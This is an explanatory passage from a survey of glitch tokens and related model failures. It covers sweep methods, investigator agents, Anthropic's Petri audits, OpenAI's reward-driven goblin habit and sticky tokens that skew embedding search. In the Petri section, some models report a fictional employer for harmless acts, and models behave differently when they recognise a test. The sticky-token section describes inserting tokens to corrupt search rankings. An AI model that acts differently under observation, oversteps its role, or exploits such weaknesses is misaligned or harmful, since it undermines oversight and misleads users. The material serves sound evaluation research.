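If a closed model's tokenizer is public, the tokenizer alone can shorten a sweep. Most of GPT-2's tokens are numbered in the order they were created, so high numbers tend to belong to strings that were rarer in the text used to build the tokenizer. Of the 241 merely confused tokens, 208 are in the second half of the vocabulary. Testing only that half would have found 86% of them with half the prompts, though the hit rate would have been only 1.7 times the average for the whole vocabulary.

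Long tokens contained in even longer ones are another clue, because they may be left over from byte-pair encoding. Land and Bartolo used this clue to choose the strings from the Claude 2 tokenizer mentioned earlier, including 'CandidateFaciNum', which is part of 'iCandidateFaciNum', and 'BFrontend', which is part of 'DVBFrontend'.

When even the tokenizer is secret, a tester can try tokens already confirmed as under-trained in open models. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's closed "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on strings from the company's own open models. A tester can therefore use a few dozen prompts to judge which model family's list is worth testing in full.

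### Prompts written by other models

The approaches so far search for unusual tokens, but a model can also respond strangely to a prompt made only of common words. Finding such prompts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly train or instruct other models to write them.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train "investigator" models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. The aim is to sample from the distribution of prompts $x$ given a behaviour $b$, which by Bayes' rule is

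$$P(x \mid b) \propto P(b \mid x)\,P(x).$$

The first factor is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour, and the second is the prompt's prior probability. Suppose a string of gibberish works 90% of the time but has a prior probability of $10^{-30}$, while an ordinary question works 5% of the time and has a prior probability of $10^{-15}$. Multiplying the two factors makes the question more than $10^{13}$ times as probable as the gibberish. The prompt optimisation described in the previous section mainly tries to increase the first factor, so it often produces gibberish.

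*WeirdChat* (2026), a catalogue published by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, shares several authors with the paper. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues searched six open models for unexpected responses to a single message and found over 1,300 patterns. One search method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access. The behaviours range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. In one of the milder cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and the researchers don't know why. The question contains no obviously rare string, so a ranking of tokens would not have led to it.

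Some of the behaviours appear in only 1% of responses to a prompt, so a tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. For a glitch token that a model can't repeat, the first few runs are usually enough. Judging the responses is also harder than checking for a matching string. The first version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. An automated search tends to exploit mistakes like this, so people had to review transcripts over several rounds while a model revised the judge's instructions.

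Transluce has also run over 50,000 longer conversations between chatbots and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. This failure depends on the meaning of the whole conversation, not on rare tokens.

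Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for testing what models do when they can also take actions. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user, invents files and tools, and can go back and try a different approach. Another model scores the transcript. With 111 seeds and five auditors, Anthropic collected 555 transcripts for each of 14 models. In some transcripts, the model being tested tried to report its fictional employer for wrongdoing. A few models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

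People still have to supply most of the ideas because, according to Anthropic, current models aren't particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch. Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Test recognition is much less of a concern for glitch tokens, since a model that can't produce a token will presumably fail whether or not it recognises the test.

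These methods have no equivalent of the 92%, because nobody can test every conversation. A vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens, so someone can test them all and count what a ranking missed. The nearest substitute is to give a model a hidden goal and ask an investigator to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's agent succeeded in 13% of realistic attempts, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If the attempts were independent, just four would give about a 43% chance of at least one success, so the agents probably shared some mistakes or had trouble recognising the right answer among several.

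### When each approach is worth its cost

For an open model, ranking is worth trying first because little is lost if it finds nothing. Going further down the list can take many more tests. In OLMo, continuing past the top 2% would have taken about 3,000 tests, or 9,000 prompts, to find each additional token.

A full sweep makes sense for a developer who wants to repair or block every glitch token before releasing a model, since a complete list is worth a few hours of computation. It is also the better choice if the test includes spelling or counting, because most of those failures will fall far below any reasonable cut-off. With a closed model, a tester can start with confirmed tokens from open models and sweep the vocabulary only if some of them fail.

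Guessing prompts by hand is mainly useful for following up on something odd that a user has already noticed. Having a model write the prompts costs much more, but is worth it for studying how a model treats people or uses its tools. It requires a clear description of the behaviour to look for.

A tester can also combine the last approach with a ranking. Land and Bartolo warn that glitch tokens could reach a model through retrieved documents and break the application that relies on the model. Asking a model to repeat a string can't show what an agent does after misreading a file name. Petri's seeds can specify very unusual inputs (in one, the auditor must communicate only in up and down arrows), so a tester could write a seed that puts a confirmed glitch token in the name of a file the agent has to delete.

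## What position cannot reveal

A geometric score measures the position of a token's vector after training. To predict behaviour from it, a tester must assume that tokens in unusual positions were rare in training, and that models mishandle rare tokens. The token counts from OLMo v1.7 are good evidence for the first assumption. Rarity is a weaker guide to behaviour, because models also fail on tokens that were very common in training, and because the layers above the embeddings determine how the model fails.

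### The same token in different models

Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat use the same tokenizer, and Meta trained them on the same data. If exposure alone decided which tokens fail, their lists of glitch tokens should nearly match. Li and colleagues found 1,070 tokens on both lists and put the similarity at 33.56%. This must be the number of shared tokens divided by the number that appear on at least one list,

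$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

because 1,070 is 33.56% of about 3,190, which is more than the 7B model's whole list of roughly 2,300. The 13B model's list must then have about 1,960 tokens, so each model shares about half of its list with the other. Two random lists of these lengths, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, would share only about 140.

| Models | Shared glitch tokens | Similarity |
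|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat | 1,070 | 33.56% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 41.76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% |

Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because a wrong character count is enough to put a token on a list. Testing one model twice with different wording would show how much its list varies between tests.

The two Llama models also have separate embedding matrices, so a token's position could be unusual in only one of them. Comparing Vicuna with Llama 2 13B Chat may be cleaner. If Li and colleagues used a version of Vicuna fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, the two models' embeddings should be very close, yet their lists still differ considerably.

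Two models can fail differently on the same token. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 share a tokenizer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat ' davidjl', part of a Reddit username, it wrote "justice". GPT-4 read the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). A ranking by embedding position could flag ' davidjl' as a candidate, but it couldn't predict any of these answers.

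Many glitch tokens aren't rare. Li and colleagues counted them in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. In the smallest, Alpaca-52k, 4.2% of the tokens were glitch tokens for Llama 2 7B Chat. Glitch tokens make up about 7% of that model's vocabulary, so on average they occurred more than half as often as other tokens. A few very common glitch tokens could account for much of this, but tokens absent from training should hardly appear in such text.

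In one of its failures, Vicuna spelled the token 'doesn', the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". Vicuna must have seen this token very often, so a score that detects rare tokens is unlikely to flag it.

### Failures that depend on the surrounding text

A token's geometric score is the same in every prompt. But *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), a post by the LessWrong user Lao Mein, reports that almost all of GPT-2's glitch tokens make the model behave unusually only inside a longer prompt. Just two of the tokens Lao Mein examined led to strange text when used as the entire prompt.

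The post is mainly about fragments left over from byte-pair encoding, such as ' practition'. GPT-2's vocabulary also contains ' practitioner' and ' practitioners', so the tokenizer almost never uses the fragment. Lao Mein found it only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings, words broken across lines and forms of "practitioning".

A typing error can bring the fragment back. The tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into ' practition' and 'err', rather than the more obvious ' practitioner' and 'r'. This split puzzled Lao Mein, and it follows from how byte-pair encoding works. The tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, and GPT-2's token numbers record that order. 'err' is token 8,056 and ' practitioner' is token 32,110, so the tokenizer builds 'err' first, which leaves no separate "er" to attach to ' practition'. A tester can use a ranking to identify ' practition'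 as a candidate, but can't learn from it that an extra "r" will put the token into a prompt.

Other problems arise from combinations of well-trained tokens. Commenters on the post pointed out that GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for every number below 1,000 and none for larger numbers, so it splits longer numbers into groups. Suppose a model has to add 1234 and 567. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, the numbers become 123|4 and 567, so the token '123' stands for 1,230 while '567' stands for 567. Grouping from the right gives 1|234 and 567, which lines up the hundreds, tens and ones.

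Chizhov and colleagues cite earlier research in which grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic. One commenter claimed that GPT-4o is better at mathematics when the number of digits is divisible by three, which fits grouping from the left, but reported no test. All the tokens involved are common, whatever the size of the effect.

Testing every pair of tokens is also difficult, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A geometric score can shorten that list only if at least one token in the harmful pair is unusual by itself.

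### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward used in training, a cause unrelated to rare tokens.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. Use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

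The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without them during training. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread, in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became training examples, and the examples made the words more common still. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

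OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

Embedding positions would very probably not have exposed the habit, though this is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't discuss embeddings. "Goblin" is an ordinary English word, and the prompts that led to it needed no odd tokens. A model also uses the same output embeddings whichever personality the user chooses, so a large difference between personalities must come from $h$, the vector that the last layer computes from the text so far.

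The increase between versions didn't require a large change in any embedding either. When a token's probability is small, it is roughly proportional to $\exp(v \cdot h)$, so a 175% increase, which multiplies the probability by 2.75, requires the score $v \cdot h$ to rise by only $\ln 2.75 \approx 1.0$. Training could produce this by changing $h$ alone. OpenAI could have compared the embedding of "goblin" before and after training, but only after suspecting that word. In practice, people noticed the goblins by reading the model's answers.

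### Borrowing candidates for closed models

Computing the scores also requires the embedding matrices, so anyone testing a closed model has to take candidates from an open model with the same tokenizer, as Rumbelow and Watkins did.

Testing one model with another's list of glitch tokens works to the extent that the two models fail on the same tokens. A tester with the complete list for Llama 2 7B Chat could have found about 55% of the glitch tokens in the 13B model, and about 47% of the tokens tested would have been glitch tokens there. If the lists for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are equally long, each contains about 79% of the tokens in the other. Models from different developers probably share fewer glitch tokens, because their training data differs more.

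Land and Bartolo tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on candidate tokens such as ' ForCanBeConverted', 'useRalative' and ' typingsJapgolly', which they took from open models that use modified versions of the same tokenizer, including Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3. The OpenAI models miscopied many of these tokens and sometimes produced repetitive output.

GPT-4o has a larger tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo analysed its public vocabulary directly. They found under-trained tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Another token, the single character 頃, appeared to make the model end its answer.

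Token numbers can mislead a tester who has a model's vocabulary but not its weights. Lao Mein suggests looking for fragments whose token numbers are close to those of the longer tokens that contain them, as with ' TheNitrome' and ' TheNitromeFan'. This search would miss ' practition', which also hardly ever occurs alone but comes 6,439 places before ' practitioners'. The gap is large because the fragment's occurrences are split between the singular and the plural. Each is less frequent than the fragment was, so the tokenizer creates both much later.

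Closed models can also change without notice, so a failed test on one is evidence only about the version running that day. When the reported strings stopped causing trouble in ChatGPT in February 2023, outsiders couldn't examine the weights, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, replaced it or filtered the input. Willison's post about ' davidjl' dates from June of that year, so the change to ChatGPT had not removed such tokens from GPT-4.

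### Using glitch tokens to identify a model

A closed model's failures can reveal which model it was fine-tuned from. If a token doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning is unlikely to correct a strange reading of it, so that reading can survive from the original model. LessWrong's *Glitch tokens* index lists a February 2023 post on the subject by janus and jdp, titled *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*.

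The answers to ' SolidGoldMagikarp' are one such clue. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to repeat the token, it wrote "Distribute", as ChatGPT had. Two unrelated models would be unlikely to produce this word by chance.

If two models merely fail on the same token, that is much weaker evidence that one is based on the other. Different organisations trained GPT-J and GPT-3, but both models had trouble with strings from GPT-2's vocabulary because they shared that vocabulary. The failures that linked Mistral's "medium" model to Llama 2 therefore suggest a shared tokenizer, and the leak is more specific evidence that one model was based on the other.

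Land and Bartolo also noticed that Mistral's "large" model, while copying difficult strings, sometimes wrote special tokens that users don't normally see, including a marker for tool calls and a numbered control token. Mistral's tokenizer for another model, 8x22B, later turned out to contain both.

### Glitch tokens in current models

Tang and colleagues' full sweeps show that the problem persists in open models. There is little evidence about closed models released in 2025 and 2026. Land and Bartolo tested closed models only up to GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the claims about newer ones come from forum posts.

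Glitch tokens could become either less or more common. Lao Mein suspects that many of the fragments no longer cause glitches, because larger training sets contain even rare misspellings often enough for the model to learn the tokens. At the rate found in OpenWebText, ' practition' would appear about 13,000 times in a collection a thousand times as large. The token is still in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but those models may handle it normally.

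Training on more text doesn't help if the developer has filtered out the only source of a string. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to about 100,000 in GPT-4 and over 250,000 in Google's Gemma models, which leaves room for more rare strings. Training a larger model didn't solve the problem for Qwen1.5, which has about 150,000 tokens. Its 72-billion-parameter chat version failed on 2,047 of the 2,968 candidates that Land and Bartolo tested.

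### Whether better tokenizers remove the supply

Most under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, so developers can prevent many of them. Land and Bartolo recommend processing both sets of text the same way, choosing tokenizer text that resembles the model's training data, and ranking the tokens after a small trial run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can count towards a merge.

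Chizhov and colleagues' tokenizers for code apply a similar limit to repositories. As described earlier, $F$ is the frequency of a pair, $R$ the number of repositories that contain it and $L$ the number of programming languages. Their full comparison shows which part of the formula matters most:

| Value used to choose merges | Pairs skipped | Confirmed under-trained, of 646 tested | Bytes of text per token |
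|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ (ordinary method) | None | 640 | 3.623 |
| $F$ | In fewer than four languages | 52 | 3.623 |
| $F \cdot \log(R+1)$ | None | 202 | 3.641 |
| $F \cdot \log R$ | None | 72 | 3.643 |
| $F \cdot \log R \cdot L$ | None | 44 | 3.642 |

The formulas with $\log(R+1)$ and $\log R$ differ mainly for pairs found in a single repository, because only $\log R$ gives them a value of zero. Switching to $\log R$ reduced the number of confirmed tokens from 202 to 72, so names from single projects were evidently a major source of the confirmed tokens.

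The improved tokenizers also encoded slightly more text per token than the ordinary one. Once trained, they split text in the same way, so a developer could adopt the method without changing other software. However, Chizhov and colleagues tested it only on code and on very small models. They think documents or books could replace repositories in a tokenizer for ordinary language, but they haven't tried this.

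*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages, English and code. The first 90% of its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens comes from ordinary byte-pair encoding within words. For the rest, merges can cross spaces, which can produce tokens such as "in the morning". These long phrases made of common words should occur more often than the fragments and names that ordinary merging would add at this stage.

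To test this, they trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the new tokenizer and one with an ordinary tokenizer that shared the first 90% of its vocabulary. They then scored the tokens by Land and Bartolo's cosine distance, using unused dummy tokens as the reference. The model with the new tokenizer had far fewer suspicious tokens. But they compared the tokens only by position and did not prompt the models to check their behavior, so the result is evidence of fewer candidates, not necessarily of fewer glitch tokens.

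Merging across spaces may not help everywhere. Chizhov and colleagues warn that it could make a tokenizer more dependent on its training text. When they tried an existing method of this kind on code, the resulting tokenizer used 29,375 of its tokens on new code, compared with 29,240 for the ordinary tokenizer and 31,567 for their own.

Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is harder, because the new tokens have no embeddings. Rana and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 1B. If the old tokenizer split a new token into $k$ pieces, they started the new token at the average of the pieces' embeddings:

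$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

They then trained only the embeddings and the output layer on 40 billion tokens. On a few benchmarks, the average score stayed at 0.34 for English and fell from 0.58 to 0.57 for Indian languages.

Starting a new token's embedding at the average of its pieces' embeddings could mislead a tester who ranks tokens by norm. If the embeddings of $k$ pieces have length 1 and are roughly at right angles, their average has length about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a token made from four pieces starts at about half the normal length. A short embedding in such a model may therefore reflect how the developers created the token as well as how rarely the model saw it.

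None of these studies shows that the largest developers have adopted the new methods. In 2026, Sun and colleagues still classified about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers as leftovers. Better tokenizers could remove many of these tokens, but so far the best evidence comes from small models trained for research.

### Sticky tokens in text-embedding models

Without ranking tokens by position, researchers have found a related failure in text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Search programs compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. In 2024, participants in a discussion on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, reported that inserting certain tokens, such as the Romanian word "lucrarea", into a sentence could make it look more similar to an unrelated one.

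Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect systematically in *Sticking to the Mean*. They found that such tokens pull the similarity between sentences towards $u$, the average similarity between the model's token embeddings, rather than always raising it. In one small model, Sentence-T5 base, $u$ is about 0.8, and repeatedly adding "lucrarea" brought the similarity of most sentence pairs close to that value. Adding "and" had much less effect.

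Their definition calls a token $t$ sticky if

$$|\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, I(s_2, t, n)) - u| \le \epsilon$$

for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $I(s_2, t, n)$ is the second sentence after $n$ insertions of the token at the start, at the end or in random places. The threshold $\epsilon$ sets how close the similarity has to be to $u$.

This can easily spoil a search. If a relevant document has a similarity of 0.75 to a query and an irrelevant one has 0.60, adding enough copies of a sticky token to the irrelevant document raises its similarity to about 0.8, and it then ranks above the relevant one. On one search benchmark, inserting sticky tokens reduced the accuracy of some models by more than half.

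Checking every token against every pair of sentences would take too long, so Chen and colleagues keep only pairs with a similarity below $u$, where the effect is easiest to see. They insert each token into a small sample of these pairs and select the 2% of tokens that raise the similarity most consistently. They then test the selected tokens on all the remaining pairs. For Sentence-T5 base, this test confirmed 21 of 642 candidates. Across 40 models, they found 868 sticky tokens.

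Chen and colleagues also examined the models' attention patterns and found that sticky tokens crowd out the rest of the text. This may explain the effect, because if the repeated token dominates a passage's vector, passages with quite different meanings end up with nearly the same vector.

A geometric score might also flag many of the sticky tokens, since they are special markers, unused placeholders or fragments of words from various languages. But the list for one model, E5 base, includes "carpet", "heating" and "human", which a ranking designed to find rarely trained tokens would probably miss.
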